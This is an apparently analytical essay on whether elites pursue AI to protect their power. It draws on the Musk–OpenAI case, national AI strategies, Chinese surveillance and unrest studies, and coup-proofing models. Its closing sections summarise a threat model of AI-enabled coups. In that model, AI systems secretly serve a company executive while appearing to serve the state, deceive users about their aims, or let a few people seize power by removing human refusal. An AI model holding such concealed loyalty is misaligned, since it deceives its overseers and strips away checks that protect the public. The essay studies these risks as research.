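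The court therefore decided nothing about the founders' motives. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found the claims were too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk correctly objected, in remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, that nobody had ruled on the substance. But he also claimed there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, which the court did not find. Nor did it endorse OpenAI's argument that its mission had never changed.

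Musk said he would appeal. As of August 2026, Gonzalez Rogers had not ruled on his request for a judgment he could appeal immediately, according to Mondaq. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open, and a retired federal judge was trying to mediate.

The remedies Musk requested fit more than one motive. He asked for more than $130 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him, which suits a donor defending a charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring, which would have suited him as the owner of xAI, a competing AI company he founded in 2023. The evidence included texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed possibly buying OpenAI together. Those discussions fit poorly with his stated fear of any one company controlling AI.

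### "Better us than them"

In his email about Google, Altman argued that AI was coming anyway and that a worse group might build it first, so his own group should hurry. Companies and governments have used the same argument ever since. People can sincerely believe it and also benefit from it.

Sutskever's case for making OpenAI less open is an example, since withholding research might protect the public from an unscrupulous developer but would also protect OpenAI's lead. Similarly, Musk's fear of China could have been sincere and still supported what he wanted. On 21 July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman took the new course to mean a for-profit company from 2018 and,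 later, a government project. Within two months Musk was asking for a majority of that company.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the same Chinese plan. Some people who warn of the race have legitimate concerns, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. The article also argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. Even if it does, officials who believe in the race are sincere, and their continued belief is enough for a company seeking a contract.

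A speaker's willingness to accept limits on his own side is a better test of his motives than his sincerity. Someone who wants his side to win because its rivals would rule without restraint should welcome restraints on his own side too. Sutskever and Brockman applied this test to Musk when they asked for a guarantee that his control would end.

### What American and Chinese strategies contain

*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) traces a growing emphasis on rivalry in American government documents about AI. In 2017 a bill in Congress treated AI as vital to prosperity. A 2019 executive order tied American leadership in AI to national security, and by 2024 a commission on relations with China was calling for investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a framework that The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and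 the emerging AI governance race* summarizes as deregulation, national innovation and technological supremacy.

Governments also cite growth and public services, alongside the rivalry, in their programmes for research institutes and worker training. They mention domestic order much less often. The closest example in the 2025 plan is a recommendation that the federal government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". This gives officials some influence over the models' answers, although the stated aim is objectivity.

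China published its own plan a few days later, covering international cooperation, common standards and ethical safeguards. That plan was written largely for foreign readers, so China's domestic plans are a better guide to what the government wants at home. The 2017 plan links AI to agriculture and manufacturing, but also to domestic security and surveillance. The State Council, China's cabinet, expects in that plan that AI will detect changes in how groups of people think and feel, and it describes AI's role in maintaining social stability as irreplaceable. The council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 deal mainly with science, industry, consumption and services, but also call for using AI in public-safety warnings and policing.

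Social stability is broader than regime security. It covers crime and disasters as well as protest, and most people want protection from the first two. Monitoring the mood of groups looks closer to regime security, because it could warn a government of organized opposition. The contrast in wording may also make the Chinese and American governments' motives look more different than they are. The Chinese Communist Party treats its own rule as part of national security, so its officials can write about stability openly, while an American official who feared losing power would have to describe that motive in other terms.

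China's leaders also see AI as a threat to stability. Mark and Morison compared how governments frame the problems with algorithmic decision-making. According to the summary by Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025) in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, the US stresses gaps in innovation, the EU a lack of trust, and China risks to stability. A government worried about algorithms' effect on public order has a reason to restrict them, but it may still want them for its own police. That would be selective adoption, similar to the Ottomans'.

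The desire for economic growth could explain much of this without any fear. The German research institute GIGA groups the US, the UK, Israel, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, China and Qatar together as countries that favour business innovation and economic growth through light regulation. The group includes democracies, monarchies and a one-party state, so evidently a government doesn't need to fear its citizens to want a large AI industry.

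Both governments' actions in 2026 also leave their motives unclear. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* describes reports that the Trump administration discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and other laboratories, and that a Chinese state-backed fund was close to investing in DeepSeek. A stake brings in money, helps keep foreign owners out and gives officials influence over the company, and any of these could have been the reason.

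### Wang's study of four countries

Wang's article is the most direct attempt to connect what leaders say about AI rivalry with what their governments build. It starts from the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that preparing for war drove European states to centralize power, raise money and develop an administration. Wang proposes that competition over AI is having a similar effect, and predicts that a state will invest more in its own capacity the more sharply its leaders perceive a rival.

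Wang compares the US, France, Brazil and Singapore, using statements by their leaders, executives and legislatures since 2017 to judge how they saw the competition. He then rates the growth of four kinds of state capacity:

- **Coercive:** power to direct companies and agencies by means other than the market.
- **Extractive:** ability to raise money, data and other resources.
- **Delivery:** ability to coordinate others and provide things like research networks and training.
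- **Informational:** ability to gather and analyse what policymakers need to know.

| Country | How leaders saw the competition | Coercive | Extractive | Delivery | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | China is a dangerous challenger | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| France | The US and China threaten French independence | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Brazil | Little pressure, with AI linked to sovereignty only in 2024 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
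| Singapore | AI is a matter of national survival | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The ratings follow the pattern Wang expects, with the US at the top and Brazil at the bottom. But he chose four countries that had all expanded their capacity, so the study can't show what a government does when it perceives no rival. Brazil comes closest, but it also had low research spending and slow, fragmented policymaking, either of which could explain its modest effort. The measures of cause and effect also overlap, because one of Wang's three criteria for capacity-building is official statements that reflect leaders' perception of competition, and he uses that same perception to explain the capacity-building.

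Wang's spending comparison is also uneven. He counts the $500 billion Stargate project towards the American rating, although companies such as OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle are carrying it out. For France he uses a figure of just over €10 billion, but elsewhere in the article he mentions a €109 billion investment plan that President Emmanuel Macron called France's Stargate. That plan equals nearly 4% of France's annual output, while Stargate is under 2% of America's. On a like-for-like count, France, which named no specific rival, might have made the larger commitment for its size.

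The bigger limitation for the question of elite fear is that Wang studies foreign rivalry and does not measure how threatened leaders felt at home. In his theory, leaders may see competition as a challenge to "regime security, economic advantage, and power interests", but he doesn't try to separate the three. His term "coercive capacity" can also mislead, because the American evidence for it is mostly export controls on chips and AI models and has nothing to do with police or soldiers. The study supports the view that fear of a rival state encourages investment in AI. It doesn't establish whether leaders also want AI to protect them from their own people, and its cases don't include China, where that suspicion is strongest.

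### Which statements point to self-preservation

Motives other than self-preservation could explain nearly all of these statements. China's interest in monitoring the mood of groups is the closest to an exception, since foreign rivalry and economic growth give little reason for it, but officials might have been thinking of panics or disasters. Musk's demand for majority ownership shows a strong desire for control, but he was trying to gain a position more than keep one, and he may have believed that the technology would be safest with him.

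Most of the other statements fit several motives. The phrase "someone other than Google" could come from a worried citizen or an ambitious founder. A call for national leadership in AI could come from a president who fears China, wants growth or hopes to win an election.

Some evidence counts against self-preservation as a general explanation. OpenAI's founders had no position to defend when they started. In Brazil, supporters of the defeated president stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court in January 2023, which should have alarmed any incumbent. Yet the national AI plan that followed in 2024 was small, and Wang found its clearest progress in monitoring the technology itself. A single country proves little, and police forces may buy surveillance systems that a national strategy doesn't mention, so records of what governments buy after unrest are a better test.

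The case that elites pursue AI because they fear losing control would weaken further if governments' spending on AI followed the progress of foreign rivals and bore no relation to unrest at home. Fear of their own citizens would then be a poor explanation for the spending. The case would also weaken if leaders let courts, opposition parties and independent auditors inspect their systems, or if founders gave up the votes that protect them from dismissal. A company head's call for slower development is weaker evidence, unless the limits he proposes would also bind his own company.

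## Monitoring and suppressing opposition

Chinese police buy more facial-recognition AI after protests, according to the finance ministry's database of government contracts. How much this reveals about fear depends on what these systems do for a ruler and whether they work.

### From collecting data to making arrests

Surveillance helps a ruler most when it lets him act against a few people and leave everyone else alone. The police collect data, link it to named individuals, predict which of them are likely to cause trouble, and punish those people or buy them off.

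China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, monitored and suppressed opposition before AI played much part in it. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how the first phase gave local police a database of residents' photographs, ID numbers, addresses and households, and a list of people who might threaten stability. ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations recorded where people went, and software searched websites for keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras, and facial recognition came later. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes how Chinese officials can use such data to anticipate protests and act before they happen.

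Repression is easier before a protest than during one. A few officers can detain ten organizers the week before a march, while stopping 10,000 marchers takes a much larger force and may end in bloodshed. According to Xu, large-scale repression can also bring foreign sanctions, damage the economy, provoke more protest and split the elite. A police visit or a short detention attracts much less attention. Rulers also have reason to keep repression quiet because people who see it get better at hiding their opinions, but they may still publicize a few cases to frighten others.

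Rewards are harder to target than punishment. Xu argues that determined opponents cost more to buy off than to imprison, that other people resent the payments and may protest too, and that neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain.

### Arrests in place of public services

In selectorate theory, a ruler provides public goods when he needs the support of many people. Xu adds that he also provides them because he can't tell dangerous radicals from people who are merely dissatisfied. Clinics and pensions can keep the moderates content enough not to join the radicals, without anyone having to identify either group. With better information, the ruler can arrest the radicals instead, which costs less.

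Suppose a county has ten radicals. Its leader can spend 100 coins on clinics, which keeps the moderates at home, or he can detain suspects at 2 coins each. If one suspect in 20 is a radical, the police must detain 200 people to catch all ten, which costs 400 coins, so he builds the clinics. If one suspect in two is a radical, 20 detentions cost 40 coins, and he can drop the clinics. With these invented figures, he switches to detentions once more than one suspect in five is a radical.

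Xu tested the theory on about 2,860 Chinese counties by comparing those that received the Golden Shield systems early with those that received them later. For the first phase, Xu classed counties as early if they were in one of about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) that the ministry commended in 2006 for completing the work, and measured county spending from 1994 to 2007. For the second phase, Xu used a pilot programme that brought camera systems to about 660 counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012, and counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Where surveillance arrived, counties spent more on public security and less on welfare and agriculture. Arrests of activists also rose, and the provision of other public goods fell.

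Both measures of repression have faults, since security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime and lists of political prisoners are incomplete. Prefectures that won a commendation may also have already had more capable police. But the central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the system's cost does not fully explain the rise in local security spending. Past political arrests also did not predict which counties joined the camera pilot.

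The first phase consisted mostly of databases and ID checks, so Xu's results are more about digital surveillance in general than about AI. But if AI makes radicals easier to find, even citizens whom the police never target could be worse off, because their government would have less reason to keep them content.

### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The most detailed study of AI and unrest is by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They combined three sets of records:

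- 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports.
- Nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and firms that make facial-recognition AI.
- Software registrations and export deals for 7,837 of these firms.

One contract from 2018 required a firm to supply a police department in Heilongjiang Province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

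Beraja and colleagues followed each prefecture over time, accounting for nationwide changes and for local income, population and government revenue. A prefecture with one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more unrest in one quarter bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next. Based on the raw counts in the paper's summary table, that is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra incidents. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back.

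Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A building boom, for example, might bring land disputes and also give the police more money. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the part of unrest that depends on the weather. Storms affect whether people turn out to protest, but they give the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The researchers used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Many of the combinations also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, since weather makes little difference when nobody was planning to protest.

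The table shows how much purchases rose, in standard deviations, in the quarter after one extra standard deviation of unrest.

| Purchase | All unrest | Unrest predicted from weather |
|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI | 0.20–0.21 | 0.35–0.38 |
| High-resolution cameras | 0.42–0.44 | 0.56–0.60 |
| AI and cameras combined | 0.67–0.68 | 0.97–1.07 |

The weather-based figures for AI are probably too high. The method splits the data at random, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate. Weather could also affect purchases in other ways, for instance if floods led the police to buy emergency equipment. But weather on its own, without unrest elsewhere in the country, did not predict purchases.

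Police departments also hired significantly fewer recruits a year after buying AI, and a larger share of those recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is some of the first evidence that AI reduces the number of people a government needs for control, although replacing patrols with cameras is still far from having machines that can use force.

### Whether the systems reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI. Simply comparing places with more and less AI might have made it look as if AI causes unrest, because police buy it where there is trouble.

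In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather that encourages unrest came with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Each extra standard deviation of police AI reduced this increase by 0.23, or about a quarter. The evidence is moderately strong. Two of the four versions of the estimate are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other two only at the 10% level.

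Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Cameras and AI together reduced the effect of the weather by 0.57 to 0.66. The paper describes this as halving the effect, but the figures in its table imply a reduction of more than 60%. The same table shows that in average weather, prefectures with more of both had more unrest, perhaps because the police bought most where trouble was growing. The combined systems are therefore associated with less unrest only when the weather is noticeably more conducive to protest than average.

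Two placebo tests checked for other explanations. If the explanation were that well-run local governments both buy AI and have fewer protests, then AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies should also appear to reduce unrest. Its estimated effect was 0.04 to 0.05 and not statistically significant. If earlier unrest had changed how a place responds to weather, perhaps through harsher policing in general, then past unrest should show the same pattern as AI, but its effect was close to zero. The first test is not decisive, because a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent suggests that the gap between police AI and other AI could be due to chance.

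The data record only unrest that reached the news, so a fall in recorded unrest could mean that the system prevented protests or that it let the police break them up before any journalist heard of them. Censorship is a less likely explanation because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are to report.

In MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Martin Beraja says the results suggest the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". But the paper warns against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

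### How police contracts helped AI firms

Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied each firm's first contract with a public security agency in a prefecture that had just had above-median unrest. Within two years, the firm had produced about 10.7 more software products than otherwise expected, a rise of 48.6%. About 3.5 of these were for governments, 5.1 for commercial customers, and the rest for general use. This is probably because police contracts provide both money and data. A firm that trains its software on police video can use what it learns to build products for shops.

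Winning any government contract might have helped, so Beraja and colleagues also compared these firms with others that won contracts from non-police agencies in similar places. Police contracts were still associated with 9.8 more products. With controls for firm and contract size, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant, although controlling for contract size removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. They found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

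The contracts also made firms 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. The paper calls this a tripling, but the estimate depends on a small number of companies, because only about 1% of firms that had won such a contract exported between 2014 and 2021.

If these results are right, AI for repression may cost a ruler less than assumed in the earlier illustration. It may even pay for itself, with each round of police purchases leading to better software for the next. The study can't rule out that facial recognition drew talent and money away from other fields. But if it didn't, rulers can buy these systems without sacrificing growth, so the purchases aren't clear evidence of fear.

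### What the purchases show about motive

A local police force that buys facial recognition three months after a protest is unlikely to be doing so to catch up with the United States, boost economic growth or gain prestige. The timing therefore makes the purchases much better evidence of a concern with domestic control than anything in China's published strategies.

It is less clear whose concern this was. Beraja and colleagues call the contracts politically motivated but acknowledge that they infer the motive from the timing. They argue that the contracts were not just for show, because the police also bought cameras and changed their staffing. That suggests the police expected the systems to work, but it does not show why they wanted less unrest. Some of the incidents were demands for material aid, which hardly threaten the Communist Party's rule, and a police chief may just want to prevent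 violence.

Xu notes that county leaders' promotions depend on keeping their area stable, so an official might also buy surveillance out of fear of his superiors. He would still be an incumbent afraid of losing his position, but the national leaders far above him may be calm. Those leaders created the incentives, however, presumably because they worry about unrest.

Police made most of their purchases after unrest, which counts slightly against the view that sensible leaders act on threats before they materialize. Perhaps local police didn't foresee the unrest, or perhaps they could get the money only once it had happened.

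### Exports of surveillance AI

The same four economists then looked at whether governments elsewhere buy surveillance AI for similar reasons. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021 from company announcements and news reports. Among the 100 largest economies, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

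The researchers compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, to separate demand for surveillance from demand for technology in general. On this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 3 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI from a given country. The difference was 22 points for imports from China and close to zero for imports from the United States. China's exports of the other advanced products showed no such tilt towards autocracies.

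Mature democracies also buy a lot of surveillance AI. They averaged 18.2 import deals each, against 8.5 for the other group, mainly because they are richer. Buying surveillance AI therefore does not by itself show that the buyer is an autocrat afraid of losing control.

Beraja and colleagues report that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years of greater unrest, and that imports had not been rising before the unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technology. This suggests that the link between unrest and purchases extends beyond Chinese police departments.

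This evidence is rougher than the Chinese contract data. Many of the deals were between private companies, although those companies often resell to governments. The measure of unrest is also very broad, covering investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots. Imports in years of unrest coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, but the technology may not have caused the decline, since a ruler who is already dismantling elections also has reason to buy surveillance technology.

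### Why a ruler may still be badly informed

People who know the state is watching them hide what they think, which makes the data less reliable. A lack of open opposition may mean that people are content, or that they are waiting for someone else to act first. Xu calls the ruler's ignorance of individual citizens' views a vertical information problem. Surveillance reduces this problem by recording what people do when they aren't being careful, but Xu accepts that repression could make it worse in the long run as people learn to be careful everywhere.

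Even good predictions produce many false alarms when radicals are rare. A Chinese county has about 500,000 residents on average. Suppose 50 of them would organize a protest, and an AI system flags 45 of those 50, along with 1% of everyone else. The police would have about 5,000 innocent suspects, and fewer than one suspect in 100 would be an organizer. That is far below the one in five that made arrests worthwhile in the earlier example. The police can raise this share by starting from a short list of known activists, but then they will miss people who are new to politics.

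Officials may also mislead the leadership. A county leader whose promotion depends on stability has reason to report that all is well, and surveillance can help him hide problems. When the police use a ticket-booking alert to stop a petitioner on the way to Beijing, the complaint never reaches the central government, which then knows less than it would have without the surveillance. China's censors have generally tolerated news of local unrest, perhaps partly because Beijing can learn from it what local officials might not report.

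AI could inherit these gaps. A system learns to recognize dissent from examples, so if censors have deleted most of them, it may miss new dissent, especially when people switch to jokes and code words. A system trained on arrest records learns whom the police suspected, not necessarily who was dangerous. These problems are easier to fix than human caution, since a state can keep the posts it deletes from public view for its own use. Censorship also affects what citizens believe, and chatbots may extend that effect.

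China still relies on people for much of this work. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the country's system as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organizations. Members of a neighbourhood committee can find out things that a camera can't record, but they may also protect a neighbour or settle a grudge.

### Newer systems

Facial recognition in the 2010s was far less capable than advanced AI. It could match a face in a crowd to a name, but it could not interpret speech, and a person still had to decide whether the name mattered. All the measured effects on unrest come from systems of that generation.

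Language models could make it much cheaper to read what people write. If the 500,000 residents of a county each send 20 messages a day, and an officer can read 5,000 messages a day, reading everything would take 2,000 officers. No county could afford that, which is why the Golden Shield searched for keywords. A language model could read all the messages and pick up sarcasm or a veiled invitation to meet. But it would still raise false alarms, and people who knew about it might say less online. Estimates of how much these models have improved political surveillance still rest largely on inference.

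A more recent comparison looks at how surveillance systems are run. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems from conception to current use:

- Flock Safety's automated licence-plate readers in the United States
- Police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, which screened welfare applications in the Netherlands
- Lavender, an Israeli military system
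- The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese policing system
- Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system

They found that the same features enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, though they had expected the features to differ greatly. Governments gave administrative data to law enforcement, regulation left gaps, staff ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge, and some systems recorded traits that identify vulnerable groups.

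### Surveillance in democracies

The comparison doesn't show that democratic governments use these systems to suppress opposition, and SlimmeCheck had nothing to do with political opponents. Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted a framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism and had enough public documentation to study, so we can't use these six cases to estimate how common the problem is. They examined the systems' design and operation but did not measure effects on protest or voting.

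Their results are more relevant to capability than to motive. A town may buy licence-plate readers to catch car thieves, without any politician feeling threatened. A later incumbent who does feel threatened would already have the cameras, and would only need to change who may search the records and for what purpose. Sania and colleagues found that scattered systems can escape oversight as easily as centralized ones, because responsibility is divided among so many agencies and companies that none is clearly accountable for misuse.

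Democracies have sometimes limited surveillance after it was already in use. Xu notes that in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Congress restricted the government's collection of phone records. In Britain, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff in 2018. Ed Bridges, a campaigner who was there, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the technology unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police rewrote their rules and continued using the technology. Bridges could sue because the police had used their cameras openly, whereas Congress acted only after an insider had leaked secret documents.

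## Replacing the soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

A ruler can use surveillance to identify people to arrest, but still needs other people to arrest them. Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse, stall or change sides, and an army that can protect a ruler from everyone else can also remove him. This guardianship dilemma gives rulers a direct reason to want machines in place of people.

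### When a general stays loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reduce the problem to a game between a ruler and a general:

1. The ruler picks a general and decides how strong an army to give him.
2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup against the ruler's own guards.
3. Whoever is left in charge faces a threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion.

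A coup doesn't make the enemy go away, so a general gains from taking over only if he then survives that enemy. The officers who seized power in Mali in March 2012, for example, still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight.

Say that ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present privileges are worth *b*, and death or prison is worth 0. A coup costs him *c* whether or not it works. The ruler's guards have a strength of 1, the army has a strength of *s* (its resources multiplied by the general's competence), and the enemy has a strength of *T*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so the army beats the guards with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the enemy with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). The general stays loyal if

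*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − *b* − *c*]

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate their results with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. With those values, an army of strength 4 is loyal only if the enemy's strength is at least 3.3.

| Enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (*T* = 4) | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 | Stays loyal |
| Weak (*T* = 1) | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 | Attempts a coup |

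A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup by keeping the army small enough. Against the weak enemy, an army of strength 2 would stay loyal, but it would win only two thirds of the time instead of four fifths. In the model, rulers always accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for the army's loyalty.

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from uncertainty about threats rather than from the threats themselves. A coup happens when the general knows how strong the enemy is and the ruler doesn't. For example, an army of strength 2 is safe for the ruler, but it has only a one in three chance against the strong enemy. An army of strength 4 has an even chance, but it will turn on him if the enemy proves weak. Leaving aside what the army costs, he should choose the stronger army only if he is at least about three-quarters sure that the enemy is strong.

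Evidence from wars is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* that the risk of coups declines during prolonged wars between states. But they explain the decline differently, arguing that war closes off many of the ways officers plot.

The general in this game always fights the outside enemy, but real soldiers can also stand aside. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because those armies may not defend them against an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to save the ruler.

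### The usual remedies and their cost

Rulers have tried many ways to protect themselves from their own armies, a practice scholars call coup-proofing. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth, 2016) reviews the main methods. Rulers split the army into rival forces or create a second army beside it. They rotate commanders, purge suspect officers, promote loyal ones, and limit joint training and communication between branches. They can also give the army more resources to win its goodwill, but those resources make a later coup more likely to succeed.

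Rival forces seem to make coups less likely to succeed, but not less likely to be attempted. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found this pattern using data from many countries and sixteen case studies. Rival forces worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, but creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Such forces can cause discontent among regular soldiers, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

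The evidence on other ways to prevent coups is mixed. Sudduth reports that Philip Roessler found fewer coup attempts in sub-Saharan Africa after rulers purged rival elites and their ethnic groups, but he also argues that such purges leave a regime vulnerable to civil war. Jonathan Powell found that regimes with larger paramilitary forces had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, while the number of separate forces made no difference.

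Coup-proofing also makes armies worse at fighting. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that the more a country coup-proofs its army relative to its opponent, the less effective it is on the battlefield. Officers who owe their posts to loyalty have less reason to learn to lead, and units that never train together can't coordinate. Sudduth gives the example of Libya, whose army fought badly in Chad after Muammar Gaddafi had promoted officers by ethnic and religious affiliation, rotated them often and restricted joint training.

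Scholars dispute whether rulers deliberately choose less competent generals. McMahon and Slantchev think they don't, because a ruler can limit a competent general's resources instead of letting an incompetent one waste them. They followed 27 members of Saddam Hussein's high command from the last two years of the Iran–Iraq War. By 1990 or 1991, 11 still held the same post and 8 had been promoted, so Saddam evidently didn't purge his proven commanders after the war. But this evidence covers only the top of the army for a few years. The studies in Sudduth's review describe Saddam punishing some competent officers and restricting contact between commanders. He may have kept good generals while making it hard for them to work together.

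Coup-proofing is good evidence that a ruler fears his own army, because a ruler who cared only about foreign enemies would not weaken it. A ruler who weakens his army may look for other sources of military strength. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that such rulers turn to alliances and to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons could serve the same purpose, and a ruler who had already crippled his officer corps would have the most to gain from them.

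### Refusals in Seoul and Berlin

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. The officer responsible for the capital's airspace testified that he had held back the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight, which delayed them by roughly 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his superior had ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out of the building. Cho also testified that he had told troops on their way there not to cross a bridge over the Han River. Meanwhile, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

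Officials played a similar part in Germany in March 1920. A naval brigade that the government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. Most senior civil servants in the ministries refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and the trade unions called a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. The strike had shut down much of the city, so the officials were only partly responsible for his failure.

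The elected government had fled Berlin because most army leaders refused to send troops against the brigade. This is the kind of disloyalty Paine describes, and it helped the coup. A machine army that reliably defended the constitution would have protected German democracy better than its generals did. Whether AI would weaken or strengthen the check on power depends on whose orders it puts first.

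### Three ways AI could remove the check

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people's reluctance to follow unlawful or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that AI could remove this check. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

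The first is AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival rushes military robots into service. Their developers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which to put first if they conflict. A head of state could ask for this obedience without planning a coup. He may just want his orders carried out, and discover later that he no longer needs anyone's consent.

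The second risk factor is concealed loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Many systems may derive from a few, so one compromised system could affect a whole workforce. Researchers have built AI systems that deceive users about their aims, but Forethought calls the deception so far basic and easy to discover. It worries that later versions may be much harder to detect, especially if the developer's technology is far ahead of the auditors'.

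The third is exclusive access. If a few officials or executives had much stronger AI than everyone else, they could use it to plan a takeover, win people over or break into military systems, even if AI had not replaced any soldiers or civil servants. Forethought adds that a plotter may need to control only part of an army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

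Loyal machines would free a ruler from the constraint in McMahon and Slantchev's model. Without a general to fear, he could build an army strong enough for the worst enemy he can imagine. But if the machines were secretly loyal to their supplier, the dilemma would return, and the ruler might have as much reason to fear that company as he had to fear his officers.

Officials can check power without openly refusing orders, because they decide how strictly to enforce a rule. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction. Drivers do this regularly, and police can choose to let it go. But when Tesla's driving software did the same, the American road safety regulator had it recalled in 2022. "Artificial bureaucrats", AI systems that exercise judgement in place of officials, could enforce every rule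 against everyone. A leader could also use them to enforce every rule only against his opponents, which today would take more staff than most governments have.

### Twenty units or one system

Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if 20 military units all obey it, and each obeys independently with probability 0.9. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If one AI system does the work of all 20 units and also obeys with probability 0.9, the order succeeds 90% of the time. The system is as likely to refuse as any single unit, but the order is more likely to succeed because only one system has to obey.

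Human units don't decide independently, though. Officers watch each other and are more willing to refuse if others do. Suppose each unit obeys with probability 0.99 half the time, when the mood favours the ruler, and 0.81 the other half, when it is against him. The average is still 0.9, but the results change considerably.

| Who must obey | All 20 obey | At least 5 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Human units deciding independently | 12% | 4% |
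| Human units that follow the mood | 42% | 16% |
| 20 copies of one AI model that behave alike | 90% | 10% |

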